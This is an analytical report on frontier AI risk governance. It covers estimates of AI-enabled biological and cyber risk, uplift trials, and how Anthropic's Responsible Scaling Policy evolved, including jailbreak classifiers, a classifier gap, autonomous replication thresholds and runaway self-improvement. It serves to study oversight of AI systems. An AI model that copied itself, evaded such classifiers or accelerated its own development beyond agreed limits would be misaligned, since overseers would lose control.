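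The record so far gives the objection some support. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of twelve companies showed in advance that its thresholds and safeguards would together keep risk below a stated limit. Google DeepMind earned partial credit for explaining why certain capabilities needed stronger security. Ten of the twelve paid little or no attention to changes in outside risk, such as attackers becoming more skilled. These companies had not derived their thresholds from a risk limit, though it is unclear whether doing so would have led them to choose different ones.

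Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the method to cyberattacks. They propose that safeguards begin once a model can complete an entire simulated network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, under fixed test conditions. But they say the justification for this threshold "does not depend on the dollar calculation", because the change from no completions to some would be reason enough. They therefore use their estimate of harm to explain why the threshold matters, not to set it. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

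A rough estimate can still show that a risk is far above a limit, even when it cannot place a threshold precisely. This estimate scales with the yearly cost of cybercrime, which might be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that whole range, releasing one of the most capable models to the public would add more than $1 billion of expected harm a year, the reference point. For release to vetted users, whether the added harm exceeds $1 billion depends on the assumptions.

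The best reply to the charge that a risk limit is decorative is that outsiders can hold a company to a stated limit. A company that publishes its limit and its assumptions has to defend the claim that only two groups are active, and critics will notice if it assumed five the year before. Using the same limit for cyberattacks and biological weapons would also prevent a company from choosing a convenient limit for each.

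This reply depends on the company publishing the limit and the assumptions before it knows how its next model will score, and on someone outside the company being able to challenge the assumptions. A government could use its intelligence on malicious groups to supply or at least check the number of attackers. Under a voluntary framework, the company can choose the limit, estimate the risk and judge whether the result is acceptable by itself.

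## Attempts to estimate risk from a measured capability

A risk limit can trigger safeguards only if someone can estimate a model's risk well enough to tell whether it exceeds the limit. Since 2025, researchers have tried to estimate this risk for biological weapons and cyberattacks, starting from what a model can do on a test. Most conclude that more capable AI would increase the risk several-fold. They are far less sure how large the risk is to begin with, and the top of a plausible range can be nearly a hundred times the bottom.

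### A survey about human-caused epidemics

The largest survey on AI and biological weapons is reported in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME.

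The median expert put the probability at 0.3 percent. Respondents then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios of what AI might be able to do. In one, a model matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests knowledge of how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. In that scenario, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5 percent.

Another scenario supposed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The median estimate was 1.25 percent, but it fell to 0.4 percent if developers kept the weights of the most advanced models private and protected those models against jailbreaks, and if DNA synthesis companies screened customers and orders.

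These medians don't show how widely the experts disagreed. The institute's summary gives confidence intervals, but they measure the precision of the medians, not the spread of the answers. A later survey by the same institute asked 77 people almost the same question, though it also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median was again 0.3 percent, but a quarter of respondents answered 0.005 percent or less and a quarter answered 1 percent or more. The middle half of the answers spans a factor of 200, far more than the fivefold increase that experts in the first survey attributed to AI.

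Most respondents to the first survey did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, o3 scored in the 95th percentile of human experts, and OpenAI's earlier o1 had scored in the 89th.

TIME read too much into a conditional forecast when it reported in a headline that current AI could make pandemics five times more likely. Respondents had estimated the risk in 2028 if a model passed the test in early 2026, years before most of them expected it. Anyone imagining such rapid progress might also have assumed that AI would be advancing quickly in other dangerous ways. In the institute's later survey, conducted after o3 had passed the test, the median was still 0.3 percent, not the predicted 1.5 percent, although the two panels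 differed and some respondents may not have known about o3's score.

### From a test result to a yearly probability

Researchers can also estimate the factors that determine a risk separately and combine them, rather than asking experts for the final probability. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for epidemics started deliberately by one person or a very small group. Its model has six inputs: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share whom existing defences would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

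Righetti then changes the inputs to reflect two AI capabilities. The first is laboratory coaching, which counts as present if a controlled trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The second is help with planning, which a panel of experts would judge. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. The ranges in brackets cover 90 percent of the probability.

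| Estimate | Without the two capabilities | With both, and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti: yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Reviewers: yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Righetti: expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers: expected deaths a year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

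Both sets of medians imply that the two capabilities would make an epidemic six or seven times as likely, close to the fivefold increase in the first survey. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Righetti also co-wrote that survey and the reviewers could see his analysis.

Righetti values the 12,000 additional expected deaths at about $100 billion, the level of damage that OpenAI's safety framework calls severe. At the same value per death, his range for total deaths with AI is equivalent to about $10 billion to $2.5 trillion in damage. The true figure could easily be a tenth of his $100 billion estimate, which would put it well below OpenAI's threshold.

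### Splitting a cyberattack into steps

The risk from cyberattacks should be easier to estimate, because researchers can start from decades of breach reports. SaferAI, a research organisation, began with a pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which linked one benchmark to one part of a risk model. The full version, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covers nine scenarios, from phishing emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray and colleagues calculate the expected yearly loss for each scenario with the same kind of formula as Anterola and colleagues, but estimate the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each makes in a year.

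To estimate P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, they divide the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 things attackers do, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. They assume that the attacker must succeed at every step, so

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of passing a step after passing the one before. To use invented numbers, an attack with four steps and a 50 percent chance at each succeeds about 6 percent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60 percent, the attack succeeds about 13 percent of the time. Modest help at every step can therefore double the risk, and modest overestimates at every step can double the estimate.

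Murray and colleagues first used incident data and case studies to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. They then asked experts to adjust the factors for models of different abilities, using tasks from Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, or BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. For each task, the experts estimated what the factor would become if attackers had a model that could solve that task and all the easier ones. They gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts revised their answers after discussing their reasons with the group.

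The final step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of possible losses that reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

This takes a lot of expert time. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, required 50 estimates from each participant. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts and had one human specialist look for implausible values.

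The researchers could compare the simulated experts with human experts only on small-firm ransomware. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. When these differences were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. Eight of the nine results therefore rely on a method that gave a much lower estimate in the only case checked against people.

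In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased expected losses. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. This is possible, but the experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very expensive outcomes and lowered the average. At least part of the estimated reduction in risk therefore came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

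The scenarios also assume that attackers can use all of a model's abilities despite its safeguards, and that defenders do not adapt. The results are therefore closer to a measure of hazard than of residual risk. The nine scenarios do not cover all cybercrime, so a company could not compare their sum with a limit on its total cyber risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

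In a reply to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post by the SaferAI team, one critic guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome of interest would be better. The team agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the method's main limitation. Some experts had complained that the task they were given had little to do with the step they had to estimate. The team plans to add practice networks, incident records and other evidence.

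The main argument for estimating each part of an attack separately is that it shows where experts disagree. The nine human experts differed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success at each step. This is partly because probabilities are capped at 100 percent and the other quantities are not, but it still suggests that better capability tests would leave much of the uncertainty.

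### How quickly the cyber estimates aged

In SaferAI's estimates, the best model at the time solved 55 percent of Cybench. Anterola and colleagues rejected that test as too easy the following year. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

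SaferAI's method partly accounts for this, because the experts also estimated the risk from a model that could solve every task on both benchmarks. Those estimates are now more relevant than the ones for 2025 models. However, the human experts were least certain about them, since no such model existed at the time.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published in July 2026, covers only self-spreading programs that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. Halstead and Righetti write that the main obstacle for attackers is developing an exceptionally powerful exploit that needs no action by the victim. They asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers overcome this obstacle. Under that assumption, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in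 damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

This gives companies a specific ability to test for, but not a way to decide what to do if they find it. The respondents disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most.

Incident data also help less with the worst attacks. A July 2026 report by van der Merwe in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series considers a catastrophe on the American power grid that would black out around 100 million people for about a week. That is roughly 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Cyber forecasters have little experience to draw on for such events, much like those who study engineered epidemics.

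### Trials with human participants

Most of these estimates rely on an expert's guess about how much a model that does well on a test would help a real person. A trial can measure this directly by giving AI to a randomly chosen group of people and comparing them with the rest.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the most ambitious published trial in biology, run by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial put 153 novices in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use several AI models available in summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Participants were given all the materials but few instructions, and attempted five tasks representing the work of reconstructing a virus.

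The researchers registered their design before participants started and their statistical plan before they knew which group each participant had been in. This made it harder to choose a measure afterwards because it gave a favourable result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders. It had a seat on the advisory board and commented on the design but had no authority over it.

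Four participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). By a standard calculation, such small numbers are compatible with a true effect anywhere from about ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on novices over eight weeks, but AI could have doubled their success rate without the trial detecting it. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling would need around 640 people.

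AI helped novices much more with work on a computer than it did in the laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants answered biology questions and did programming tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study was small, with 10 people on the written questions and 47 on the programming. The difference between the two results could mean that practical skill is the harder obstacle for novices, though the studies also differed in participants, tasks and time limits.

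The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and newer models were in use before its results appeared in February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was already the leading model on Cybench in SaferAI's October 2025 estimates. The trial's result may not hold for these newer models.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Forecasts of very rare events are hard to check against what happens. The chance of a decade without an epidemic is 97 percent if the yearly risk is 0.3 percent, and still 86 percent if the yearly risk is 1.5 percent, so ten quiet years would barely distinguish the two estimates. Researchers cannot settle such questions by theoretical argument either. Righetti notes that two researchers using similar models reached vastly different conclusions about the risk of nuclear terrorism.

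Forecasts about the steps along the way are easier to check. The first survey's respondents expected a model to match the virologists at least five years later than it did. Before Active Site released its results, the 77 respondents to the later survey gave a median forecast that 27 percent of the novices with AI would succeed, and 12 percent of those without. They expected AI to more than double the success rate, and their forecasts for both groups were too high.

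Forecasters expected models to pass a difficult written test later than they did, and to help people in a laboratory more than they did. Because these errors are in opposite directions, a developer cannot correct such forecasts by raising or lowering them all.

Subject expertise did not clearly help. The virologists' median forecasts were 40 percent with AI and 30 percent without, while the superforecasters' were 16 and 8 percent. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

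After learning the trial's results, 65 of the respondents reconsidered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak. Nine raised their estimates, 26 lowered them and 30 left them unchanged, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The estimates also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues interpret this as growing consensus, but the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, and people can agree on a wrong answer.

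Respondents also considered a future trial in which 25 percent of novices succeed with AI and 5 percent succeed without it. Given that result, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. A fivefold increase in laboratory success thus roughly doubled the estimated risk, whereas in the first survey a good score on a written test multiplied it by five. One would expect the laboratory result to raise the estimate more. The surveys used different panels, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but a company that based a trigger on one survey could get a very different answer than if it had used the other.

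### Comparing an uncertain estimate with a limit

Suppose a regulator required safeguards whenever the chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker exceeded 0.8 percent a year. If AI had both of the capabilities in Righetti's model, his central estimate of 1.0 percent would trigger safeguards but his reviewers' estimate of 0.6 percent would not, even though the two estimates are close by the standards of this field.

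To allow for the uncertainty, a cautious regulator could compare the limit with the top of each range. The rule would then require action whatever the models could do, because the top of Righetti's range is 1.4 percent even without the two capabilities. If the regulator used the bottom of the range instead, the rule would not require action even for models with both capabilities, because the figure would be only 0.15 percent. The outcome would depend on the percentile used, so a company allowed to choose the percentile could get the result it wanted.

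The industry prefers capability thresholds, but using them does not remove the difficulty of estimating risk from a measured capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) leaves open how test results translate into risk. A developer can therefore apply a capability threshold without estimating risk, but has no substitute for that estimate.

The estimates are more useful for comparing options that share the same uncertain inputs. If nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack, the total risk is also unknown, but for any given number of attempts, halving each one's chance of success would halve the risk. In the first survey, experts who disagreed about the baseline could still indicate that safeguards would remove most of the increase from AI. Murray and colleagues likewise recommend using their results to set priorities, but AI seemed to reduce risk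 in two scenarios, so even the direction of a result needs checking.

A risk model can also help identify which measurements are worth making. Righetti's laboratory threshold is an extra 10 percent of graduates being able to make a virus. A trial can test for this, and his model connects it to a yearly probability. The Active Site trial came close to testing it, though with novices and easier tasks. Its results are compatible with an improvement of up to about seven percentage points, so a similar threshold would probably not have been met in mid-2025. But the trial took eight weeks, and its results came out months later, when developers were already making decisions about newer models.

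## Anthropic's policy: from capability thresholds to risk reports

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The original policy tied particular safeguards to particular capabilities. Under the current one, Anthropic mostly reports how much risk it thinks its models pose and explains why it is going ahead. It made this change partly because it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and partly because it doubted that a company could put the higher safeguards in place alone.

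### The 2023 design

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model exceeded a certain capability level, for instance by knowing enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company would pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund of GovAI. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about models at those levels.

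Anthropic also hoped the thresholds would help it persuade governments and competitors to act. If its tests showed that a model could help produce a bioweapon, it planned to use the results as evidence. For this to work, the results had to convince people outside the company.

The first version of the policy specified much of the testing in advance, including a sixfold safety buffer. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to gain a dangerous ability. Effective compute counts gains from better algorithms as if they were extra training computation. Anthropic had to test again after every fourfold increase, so a model that had only just passed could grow fourfold before its next test and still need another 1.5-fold increase to become dangerous.

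### What changed in October 2024

Version 2.0 dropped both the fixed tests and the buffer. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons. Anthropic's best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand, and a predefined test could miss a new danger or set off a false alarm. Version 2.0 instead required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Anthropic dropped the buffer because it concluded that the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large the buffer needed to be.

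Anthropic had already failed to apply the buffer fully. In a review of the policy's first year, available on its website (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. One round of testing finished three days late. Anthropic judged that none of this had endangered anyone, and it extended the testing interval from three months of accumulated improvements to six so that staff would not have to rush.

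These changes made the trigger harder to check, because an outsider can compare a score with a fixed pass mark but has to weigh each argument in an affirmative case. But a fixed test that no longer measures the danger is of little use to outsiders, however easy it is to check. The new rule also put the burden of proof on the company, which had to apply the stricter safeguards whenever it could not show that a model was well short of the threshold.

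Anthropic's 2023 policy treated autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help, as a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 demoted it to a "checkpoint", which prompted more testing and faster preparation but no automatic safeguards. The company explained that it had chosen the threshold as a stopgap while it learned more about the threat, and now believed that autonomy at that level did not call for ASL-3. This may well have been right, but a company that found a threshold inconvenient could give the same explanation, and the policy offered no independent way to distinguish the two cases.

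### ASL-3 as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, scanned users' requests and the main model's answers and blocked dangerous material on chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards also included access controls, rewards for people who reported jailbreaks, and stronger protection for model weights.

Anthropic had not established that any model had crossed the weapons threshold. Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic later called this the "zone of ambiguity". A long laboratory trial that it supported did not settle the question.

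The ASL-3 activation shows that a capability trigger can work without a clear measurement, provided the company treats doubt as a reason to act. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build more accurate classifiers than it otherwise would have. But the precaution was practical because, by Anthropic's account, the ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost to its operations. A false alarm at that level meant extra engineering and some blocked questions from legitimate biologists. A company would have much more reason to insist on proof before adopting safeguards that might halt its business.

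Even at this level, Anthropic adjusted the standard shortly before relying on it. Version 2.2, effective on 14 May 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The company reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that worked on every question than through theft by one of a few employees. The argument is plausible for amateurs, who could hardly steal and run a large model. The change also shows how a company can make a trigger less demanding by reducing the safeguards it requires without changing the capability threshold.

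### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause promise

Anthropic doubted it could reach the higher levels. As an example, it cited the research organisation RAND's highest security standard, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND considers that standard "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it will require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose, so it rewrote the policy in February 2026 instead.

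Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two are similar for the weapons threshold that led to ASL-3, where Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing protections. They differ at the next weapons threshold, which in version 3.4 concerns models that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for these models, extended to more kinds of use, but recommends that developers in general have security roughly strong enough to keep out state-backed thieves. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had previously committed to this higher standard unilaterally, and that it dropped nuclear and radiological risks from the policy without explanation, along with references to cyber operations.

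The new version also drops the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". That sentence is gone, and Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic has yet to match them. After readers asked, version 3.1 confirmed in April that the company could still pause in other circumstances.

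### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

Under the old policy, Anthropic decided whether its own model had crossed a threshold, and faced the consequences of saying yes. At the higher levels, these might have been a pause of unknown length, so the company had a strong reason to conclude that the model fell short. Because the evidence was ambiguous, staff could have reached that conclusion without lying, by asking for one more test or reading "fully automate" a little more strictly each time they expected an unwelcome answer. Williams and Freund list this incentive among Anthropic's justifications for the rewrite, and point out that it could give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

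Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, wrote the Carnegie paper on if-then commitments and had promoted them before he joined the company. He still thinks the policy achieved something, because it got many departments with other priorities to work together on resisting jailbreaks. But he came to think the higher levels were harmful. Anthropic's leaders thought models might reach them within about two years, and he saw no way to secure the company against state-backed attackers in that time without slowing development drastically. Staff would find it harder to assess risk well if they expected an honest answer to cause such a slowdown. He therefore prefers ambitious but achievable goals, with candid reports on how much risk remains.

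Karnofsky also argues that there is no single line at which everyone would see the danger. In his view, a company would have to act on evidence too weak to convince governments, so pausing would make it look alarmist while its competitors recruited staff and raised money. He does not rule out pausing alone in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify those circumstances well enough in advance to justify a binding promise.

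That reasoning applies beyond Anthropic. Setting a trigger in advance does little to protect a company against the temptation to find a finished model's risk acceptable if the company may reconsider the trigger once it sees the political and commercial circumstances. Karnofsky in effect answers that the same temptation already existed when companies judged whether a model had crossed the threshold. This seems right about a voluntary policy that the company interprets itself, but it is a weaker argument against a trigger that someone else applies. Anthropic itself writes that third parties should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

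Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version but became more positive after studying it. Their greatest concern is that without the pause promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, Anthropic would have had to pause, which would have sent a credible warning, or break its word and face public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Publishing a report that finds the risk too high, and then justifying a release anyway, would have neither effect. They were less troubled than other critics because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

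They wanted more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or a board vote before the release of very capable models. They also argued that if the obstacle is a lack of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, and they feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse. Meta removed the words "stop development" from its framework in April 2026 and xAI dropped its numerical limits in June, although neither change can be traced to Anthropic's.

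Other critics considered the rewrite a breach of trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the company abandoned commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund reply in part that this commitment had always been conditional, but they agree that Anthropic let people believe otherwise.

### The dispute over marginal risk

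The condition was in a footnote. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version was considerably broader, and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic promised to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

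Version 3.0 moves the comparison with competitors into the main text. Anthropic argues that society faces the combined risk from all developers, so if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the total may rise. Koessler and colleagues' objection to judging a model against its competitors applies here too. Anthropic's argument is about what one company can achieve alone, while the objection is about what happens when every company reasons that way. Both can be correct, which is why both sides call for regulation.

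The policy limits how Anthropic may use the argument. Anthropic must report absolute risk, meaning the risk that remains after its safeguards regardless of what competitors do, and must acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead while the industry's total risk is high, it must also describe its competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company, must approve it in addition to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

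These rules make the reasoning visible, but they don't limit the absolute risk that the board and the Trust may accept. They also leave Anthropic to judge whether marginal risk played a "major role". Williams and Freund thought it would have been worse to keep the pause promise along with its exception, because the company would then have had a constant incentive to describe the added risk from each model as small.

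### Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each covers all the company's public models and any internal models that might pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. For each threat, staff set out the evidence on what the models can do, how they tend to behave and how well the safeguards work, and then assess the residual risk. The report must explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify that risk. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the public gets a redacted version.

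Risk Reports bring Anthropic closer to judging risk itself, but they are not risk thresholds because the policy does not state how high the assessed risk may go before the company must stop. The chief executive and the responsible officer decide that case by case.

Outside reviewers found the first report, from February 2026, weak on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the survey was small, its questions were coarse, and people are poor at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also concentrated its argument on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then.

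The second and latest report, published on 14 August 2026, runs to 186 pages and discusses an unreleased system, called only Model 2, that is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept the rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best tests. It also judged, in retrospect, that the risk from known chemical and biological weapons had been higher than it had thought, after finding a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) summarises these ratings.

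The classifier gap is a good argument for reporting residual risk. A capability trigger can work correctly and still leave people exposed if the safeguard has a gap, and a company that only had to declare ASL-3 active might never have had to explain that gap. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes the decision to cover both absolute and marginal risk, but finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the main threats. He also complains that Anthropic concedes several of his objections in the text but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

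### Defining automated research

Capability thresholds remain in version 3, and the one for automated AI research now matters most. Models that do the work of AI researchers could speed up progress so much that the other dangers arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic has defined this threshold five different ways in less than two years.

| Version | What meets the threshold | Reason for the change |
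|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development | New threshold, added because progress could outpace Anthropic's ability to assess risks |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Higher level: AI causes "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | To clarify which ability requires safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
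| 3.0, February 2026 | AI that can "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year" | General rewrite, which dropped the lower level |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically accelerates progress, for example by doubling its pace | Readers could take "doubling" to mean researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As before, but overall progress must actually speed up, or be expected to | AI that only made up for a slowdown elsewhere might have counted |

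In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had started writing reports on the risk of sabotage for its most capable models so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic removed the level, along with the promise to make an affirmative case for safety once a model reached it.

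The April change concerned researchers' productivity and the pace of AI progress, which are easy to confuse. Researchers who become twice as productive do not necessarily make AI improve twice as fast, because they may run short of computing power or find that the remaining problems are harder. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's analysis, estimates that even a fourfold gain in productivity would not double the pace of progress. Anthropic's example of doubling starts from a normal year in which developers use three times as much computation and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in effective compute. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

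The July change concerns the rate against which a doubling is measured. To use invented numbers, suppose that models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale, and that a chip shortage would now have cut this to 5. If AI's help with research brings the pace back to 10, it has doubled the rate expected without it, but models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which it intends to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. Progress may stay steady if other obstacles keep offsetting AI's contribution. The current wording therefore requires progress twice as fast as both the expected rate without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without it. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

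Each revision addressed a real question and the wording is now more exact, but applying the threshold also takes more judgement. Someone has to choose a measure of overall capability, estimate how fast it would have risen without AI, and decide how much of the increase to attribute to AI and how much to larger budgets. Anthropic concedes in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

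### The threshold met by forecast

The August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR examined the unredacted version and calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

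METR also estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This range is too wide to establish whether the true figure is above or below 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets the same evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report.

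Anthropic's statements to investors changed quickly while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its original prospectus of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. By then it was also telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it stated that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the first is about a model and the second is about a trend.

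Counting expected progress is a sensible precaution. A benchmark shows an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for proof would act late. But a forecast is harder to check than a result, and Anthropic had not published enough of its forecasts for readers to assess this one. It also did not specify how much acceleration it expected or when.

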